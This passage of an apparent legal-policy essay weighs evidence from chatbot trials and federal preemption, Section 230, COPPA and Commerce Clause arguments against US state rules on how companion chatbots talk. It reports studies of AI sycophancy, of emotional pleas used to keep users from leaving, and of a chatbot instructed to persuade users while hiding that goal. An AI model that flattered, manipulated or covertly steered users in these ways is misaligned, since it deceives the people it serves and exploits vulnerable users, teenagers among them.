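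Other trials included people who did not use a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people used one or the other every day for 21 days, and the two groups did not differ overall in loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. In a two-week study of 296 university students, texting a randomly chosen classmate reduced loneliness, but texting a supportive chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal (UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*).

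The newest trial did find harm, but in the kind of product that the companion laws target least. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Kraut and Yang (2026) report on 625 active ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. People who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely than people who gave them up for one day. The difference was small but remained two weeks after they started again. This may be because people who can't ask ChatGPT ask a colleague instead. If so, changing how the chatbot talks wouldn't help, because a cold assistant would replace that conversation as readily as a warm one.

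### Experiments with minors

Most of the new rules on tone protect minors, but nearly all of these experiments recruited adults. One exception is *I am here for you* (2025), in which at least 276 adolescents rated a "relational" chatbot, which talked like a friend, and a "transparent" one. They felt much closer to the relational chatbot (an average of 3.62 against 2.83) and trusted it a little more (3.95 against 3.64), but found the two about equally helpful.

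A state could use that last result to argue that teenagers lose little when a chatbot is less friendly. But feeling close to a chatbot isn't an injury, and a judge who recalled the Supreme Court's criticism of the "explo_e" study in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association would ask what the closeness led to. No randomized trial published by early December 2026 appears to have tested whether a banned style of speech makes minors lonelier, more dependent or less safe.

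Such trials are hard to run, because researchers can't ethically assign a child to a chatbot they expect to be harmful. Trials are also poor at detecting rare events such as the death of Sewell Setzer. Suppose that a chatbot's style raised the yearly risk of suicide among teenage users from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Among a million users, that would mean 100 more deaths a year, but a year-long trial with 1,000 teenagers would probably record none. So the lack of an effect in small trials does not show that a style is safe. Under strict scrutiny, though, this uncertainty counts against the state. Scalia wrote in *Brown* that California "bears the risk of uncertainty", and that ambiguous proof was not enough.

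### Do reminders work?

An "AI" label does little to change how much a chatbot persuades people who already know it is a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat briefly with an AI that argued for a policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. Almost 98% of those who saw the label remembered it, but 98% to 99% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to a chatbot.

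A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and to hide that goal. The chatbot's influence fell by half, to 6.3 points. A legislature could do the same for companion apps by requiring Mia's operator to disclose any instruction to keep users talking. The disclosure would tell users something they didn't know, and it would be factual, which matters under *Zauderer*.

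These conversations lasted a few minutes and concerned politics, so they can't show whether a reminder every three hours helps a teenager who talks to Mia all evening. No published trial of repeated reminders seems to exist. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that the reminders could do damage. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, a person with few friends may already know that his companion is software, and hearing it again may deepen his distress. Laestadius called it "a mistake to assume that mandated reminders will significantly reduce risks" for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. She and Campos-Castillo want researchers to test the wording of reminders and their effect on emotional dependence (Michigan State University,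 2026). Their argument is a plausible hypothesis, but a state could fairly answer that nobody has shown the damage either.

In *CompanionSim*, statements that the chatbot was an AI made raters like it less and trust its competence less. A state that thinks users trust chatbots too much might count the drop in trust as a success.

The weak evidence for reminders makes it harder to justify requiring operators to repeat the notice. But it also weakens operators' usual argument that a notice could replace a ban on certain words.

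### Measuring and removing human-like wording

A narrow rule is practical only if people can agree on what violates it. De Freitas and colleagues had two coders sort the apps' goodbyes, and they agreed almost perfectly, though both had helped write the categories. Human-likeness in general is much vaguer. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, about 80% of the outputs seemed to show human-like behavior to at least one participant, including a plain description of how people experience spirituality. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) tries to map the wordings that create this impression, which would help a legislature that wanted to name specific phrases.

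Software can measure some of this. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) score how human-like a text sounds by using a language model to compare probabilities. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in a preprint of their warmth study, describe a related score that rises when a text is more likely to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said". Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky also developed a way to make a model sound less human without hurting its performance, and found that users tend to prefer the less human-like answers. The cold models in the warmth study had error rates between 13 percentage points below and 3 points above those of the original models, so a developer can remove sympathy without adding many errors.

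So an operator would have trouble claiming that a plainer style is technically impossible. But a court would still not know how often a filter applying the law would miss a forbidden sentence or delete a harmless one. No such error rates seem to exist for New York's or Washington's rules. The work on sycophancy suggests that they would depend on the rule. According to the Cheng and colleagues preprint, an AI judge could reliably tell explicit endorsement of a user's actions from explicit disapproval, but not implicit endorsement from a neutral answer.

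### Matching the evidence to the rules

| Feature | Best evidence | Does it show cause? | Size of the effect | Would a rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pronoun "I" | 804 adults; whole style changed at once | Not for "I" alone | None on judgment, slight on trust | No evidence |
| Warm tone | Five retrained models | Yes, for training; untested on users | 7.43 points more errors | Perhaps, if it changed training |
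| Sycophancy | 2,405 adults in three experiments | Yes, for endorsing conduct; not for compliments | In live chat, about 1 point of 7 on feeling right | Not if it changed only the tone |
| Pleas at goodbye | 1,161 adults | Yes | 26 to 82 more seconds | Probably; people left sooner after a polite reply |
| Expressive voice | 981 adults over four weeks | Partly; no group without a chatbot | Tiny, and mostly favorable | No evidence |
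| Friendly style with minors | At least 276 adolescents | For feelings of closeness, not for harm | 3.62 against 2.83 | Untested |
| Notice that it is an AI | 1,500 adults, one short chat | Yes, that a label barely matters | 13.1 points of persuasion against 12.6 | Not against persuasion; repeated reminders untested |

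## Can federal law stop states from making these rules?

A federal statute can override a state's rule under the clause of the Constitution that makes valid federal law supreme over state law. This is called preemption, and an operator protected by it would not need to argue about the First Amendment or the evidence of harm. If Congress barred states from regulating chatbots, New York could not enforce its ban on flattery even if a trial proved that flattery hurts teenagers.

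Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute, as it did when it barred states from regulating airline fares. Courts can also infer preemption when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room, when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. As of early December 2026, Congress was not known to have passed a statute on how chatbots talk, so operators who argue preemption have to rely on older or more general federal law.

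### The December 2025 order

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, but an executive order instructs federal officials and cannot cancel a state statute. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that this one does not purport to preempt any state law. The Supreme Court enforced the same limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), when it held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts follow an international judgment.

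The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead directs several agencies to pressure the states. The Attorney General must form a group solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, including any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". The FTC must explain when federal consumer protection law preempts such requirements. After Commerce publishes its list, the Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

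The order also calls for a proposed federal statute, which must not preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety. Bullock notes that this exception covers only the proposal. The Justice Department could therefore still sue New York over S9051, its law on chatbots and minors, although some commentators expected agencies to leave child-safety laws alone. The exception would give less protection to Washington and Connecticut rules that forbid chatbots from claiming to be human when talking to adults.

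### What the agencies have done

The Attorney General created the litigation group on January 9 in the memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join xAI's free-speech suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The motion appeared to be the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

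In Colorado, the Justice Department alleged that the state's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not that federal law preempted it. The department said the law made companies prevent unintended racial and other disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. That argument is almost useless against a style rule, because a notice requirement or a ban on flattery does not sort people by race or sex. S9051 does treat minors differently, but courts are lenient about distinctions based on age.

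Colorado's legislature has since replaced the law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the state had already repealed the original version when the FTC singled it out in July.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a proposal published on July 7, relies on Section 5, the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that, under the FTC's theory, AI companies have led people to expect accurate answers that serve the user's goals. A company that secretly steers its model toward another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving its customers, even if it does so to obey a state law. A prominent and lasting disclosure could fix the problem. The FTC (2026) said that a law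 like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". It took comments until July 31 and was not known to have adopted a final version by early December.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups that oppose the proposal, answered that a policy statement has no legal force of its own. They cited the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to enforce its internet policy statement against Comcast, which an appeals court threw out in 2010. They also argued that the only preemption case the FTC cited isn't comparable. In that case, Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate wholesale gas rates, whereas Section 5 is a general ban on unfair and deceptive conduct. The objection about legal force is hard to answer, since even BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), which advises companies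 to take the proposal seriously, describes a policy statement as normally the least binding kind of agency guidance.

Even if a court accepted the FTC's theory, the theory would not help an operator challenge a required notice, because "You are talking to an AI" only adds a true sentence. Most bans on a way of speaking are also safe from this theory, because a chatbot does not become less truthful when it stops writing "I missed you." The theory might even help the states, because an operator that secretly trains Mia, the companion persona, to keep people online is steering the persona toward a goal that its users did not choose.

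The theory is stronger against New York's clause on deceiving minors about a chatbot's "non-sentient nature", because an operator may remove honest answers about machine consciousness to be safe. But the operator could tell users that New York law limits what the chatbot says on the subject, which would satisfy both the state and the FTC. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC might still call a state law an obstacle if the law makes undisclosed distortion more likely, but that argument would be hard to make against a rule about tone.

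### Withholding money

The order's threat to state budgets may influence legislators more than its legal theories do. It tells the Commerce Department to deny states with "onerous" AI laws part of their money from a $42.45 billion broadband program. These states would lose the money they planned to spend on things other than building networks. Bullock puts the total of such money at more than $21 billion nationwide. He considers the funding threat the provision most likely to affect state legislation, and he quotes two writers who think that small rural states need the money while California and New York can do without it.

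Lawfare, a site on law and national security, says the administration's implicit theory is that Commerce may consider a state's AI policy when it decides whether a spending plan is in the public interest. States would answer that Congress was writing about broadband. In *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court required Congress to state the conditions on its grants clearly, and a state reading the 2021 broadband statute would not expect it to govern flattery by AI.

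Commerce's list of onerous laws was due by March 11, 2026. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the Justice Department did not immediately say whether the Colorado case was part of that work. If a state lost its grant, its chatbot law would remain valid, and operators would have to obey it until legislators repealed it.

### Does Section 230 cover words that a model writes?

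Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. It expressly overrides inconsistent state laws. If somebody posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but generally not Facebook.

The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. This is a serious problem for a chatbot company, because no outside author supplies the sentence when Mia writes "I'm so happy for you". At the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that generates poetry or polemics does more than select other people's content, and so is not protected. His remark is not a holding, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox,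 who wrote the statute as members of Congress, have also said that it does not cover generative AI.

The company could reply that a model only recombines what human authors wrote, in response to what the user typed. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit protected a housing site from liability for what users wrote in an open comment box, but not for their answers to required questions about sex and sexual orientation. A model contributes much more than that questionnaire did, because it composes the sentences.

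An operator that licenses its model from another company has a slightly better argument, since it can call the developer the "other" provider. But if the operator used its system prompt to make the model warm and needy, it helped to develop the reply. The developer cannot argue that another provider supplied the model.

A Section 230 defense is also hard to combine with the operator's First Amendment defense. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit reasoned from *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. An operator that claims Mia's affection as its own speech can expect to lose Section 230 protection for the same reason.

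Section 230 is a more promising defense when someone else wrote the text. Some companion apps, for example, let users write a character's opening line. If a user wrote "I'm a real nurse" as the greeting, the operator might have immunity for that line but probably not for the model's later replies. Section 230 will therefore usually fail as a defense against a ban on a way of speaking. It is even weaker against a disclosure rule, because the operator writes the notice.

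### The children's privacy law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) ordinarily requires a parent's verifiable consent before a service collects personal information from a child under thirteen. The requirement applies to services aimed at such children and to operators who know they are dealing with one. The act bars states from imposing liability "inconsistent" with its rules. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that a state law is not inconsistent with COPPA merely because it penalizes the same conduct. The court therefore allowed families to sue under state law over the tracking of children on YouTube.

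COPPA does not regulate tone or require a chatbot to say that it is a machine, so it gives operators no real argument against a required notice or a ban on flattery. It is relevant mainly to New York's twelve-hour limit on using what a minor has disclosed. Under COPPA, a mother could let a chatbot remember her ten-year-old's asthma, but New York forbids the chatbot to use that information the next day, even with her consent.

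The operator would argue that Congress left this choice to parents and that New York took it away. *Jones* does not fully resolve this, because the state-law claims in that case matched the federal duties. The state's best reply is that a parent's consent only lifts the federal prohibition and does not give the operator a right to the data. The operator can also obey both laws by not using the data. The state would probably win. The operator's argument is even weaker for users aged thirteen to seventeen, because COPPA's consent rules do not apply to them.

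Age checks could conflict more directly with federal law. A photograph of a child counts as personal information under the FTC's COPPA rules, so an operator that estimates a ten-year-old's age from his face without a parent's consent may be violating those rules. But New York lets operators use another approved method instead of scanning faces, or skip the check and give the user the restricted version.

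### Can one state set the tone for the whole country?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. An operator would say that Mia has one personality, so a New York rule will change how she talks in Ohio.

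*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes it hard to win on that objection. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Farmers said the ban would force them to change their methods nationwide. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the idea that such an effect makes a state law almost automatically invalid, and it upheld the dismissal of the farmers' suit. New York can make the same defense, because S9051 covers only users in New York.

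The operator would then turn to *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court stopped Arizona from making a grower pack its cantaloupes inside the state. Under *Pike*, a law that favors nobody is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Bullock doubts that a court would override a legislature's judgment about the benefits of an AI law, and he reads *Ross* as generally limiting the doctrine to laws that discriminate. But the justices in *Ross* were more divided than that suggests. Justice Brett Kavanaugh counted six who would keep the balancing test, and five thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, still voted against the farmers because she thought judges could not weigh that burden against the law's benefits.

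Much may depend on whether an operator can treat New Yorkers differently from other users. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked New York's ban on sending sexual material to minors online, partly because website owners had no practical way to keep New Yorkers out. Technology has since weakened that argument. In *Greater Los Angeles Agency on Deafness v. CNN* (2014), the Ninth Circuit rejected a Commerce Clause objection to requiring captions on CNN's news site under California law, because CNN could limit the captions to visitors from California.

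A companion app can usually detect its user's approximate location, and adding a notice for one state costs almost nothing. States' different reminder intervals don't conflict either, because an hourly reminder also satisfies a three-hour rule. The Commerce Clause objection to disclosure rules is therefore very weak.

The objection is somewhat stronger against a ban on a way of speaking. An operator can instruct its model not to flatter users in New York, but the model won't follow the instruction perfectly. If filters also fail, the operator may have to train a separate model or give every user the version made for New York. Because *Pike* weighs a law's benefits against its burdens, the operator could then argue that there is little evidence that phrases like "Great question!" harm teenagers. But the pork farmers faced a similar choice between separate production lines and one national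 standard, and they lost. An operator would need to prove unusually high costs, and even then it would probably lose.

### What Congress might do

Congress can settle this question by statute, but it has repeatedly failed to agree on one. In summer 2025, it dropped a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though the sponsors had tried to exempt laws on children's online safety. The White House followed its order with a legislative framework in March 2026, as Barnes & Thornburg notes. Three months later, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* that Congress had stalled while states scrutinized how chatbots interact with children.

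On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The draft would also require large developers to address catastrophic risks.

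That wording would probably leave most style rules in place, because they regulate operators that offer chatbots to the public. Notice requirements are especially safe, since a company can display a notice without retraining its model. A company could argue that a ban on flattery regulates development because only retraining can stop a model from producing it, but the ban itself applies to what the chatbot says to a child.

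The House draft would be more likely to preempt a state rule against rewarding a model in training for the time minors spend with it, because that rule plainly targets development. Yet such a rule is easier to defend under the First Amendment than a list of forbidden phrases. If the draft became law, states would have a reason to regulate chatbots' words instead, where the constitutional objections are strongest.

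A Senate draft from September appears broader. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A general override could remove both notices and bans. Its effect on companion apps would depend on how Congress defined an AI law and whether it exempted child safety.

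Congress was not known to have passed either proposal by early December 2026, and any bills still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire. Congress could also write national rules, as the GUARD Act would for notices and minors' access to companions. A federal ban on flattery would preempt weaker state rules if Congress said so, but it would face the same First Amendment tests as New York's.
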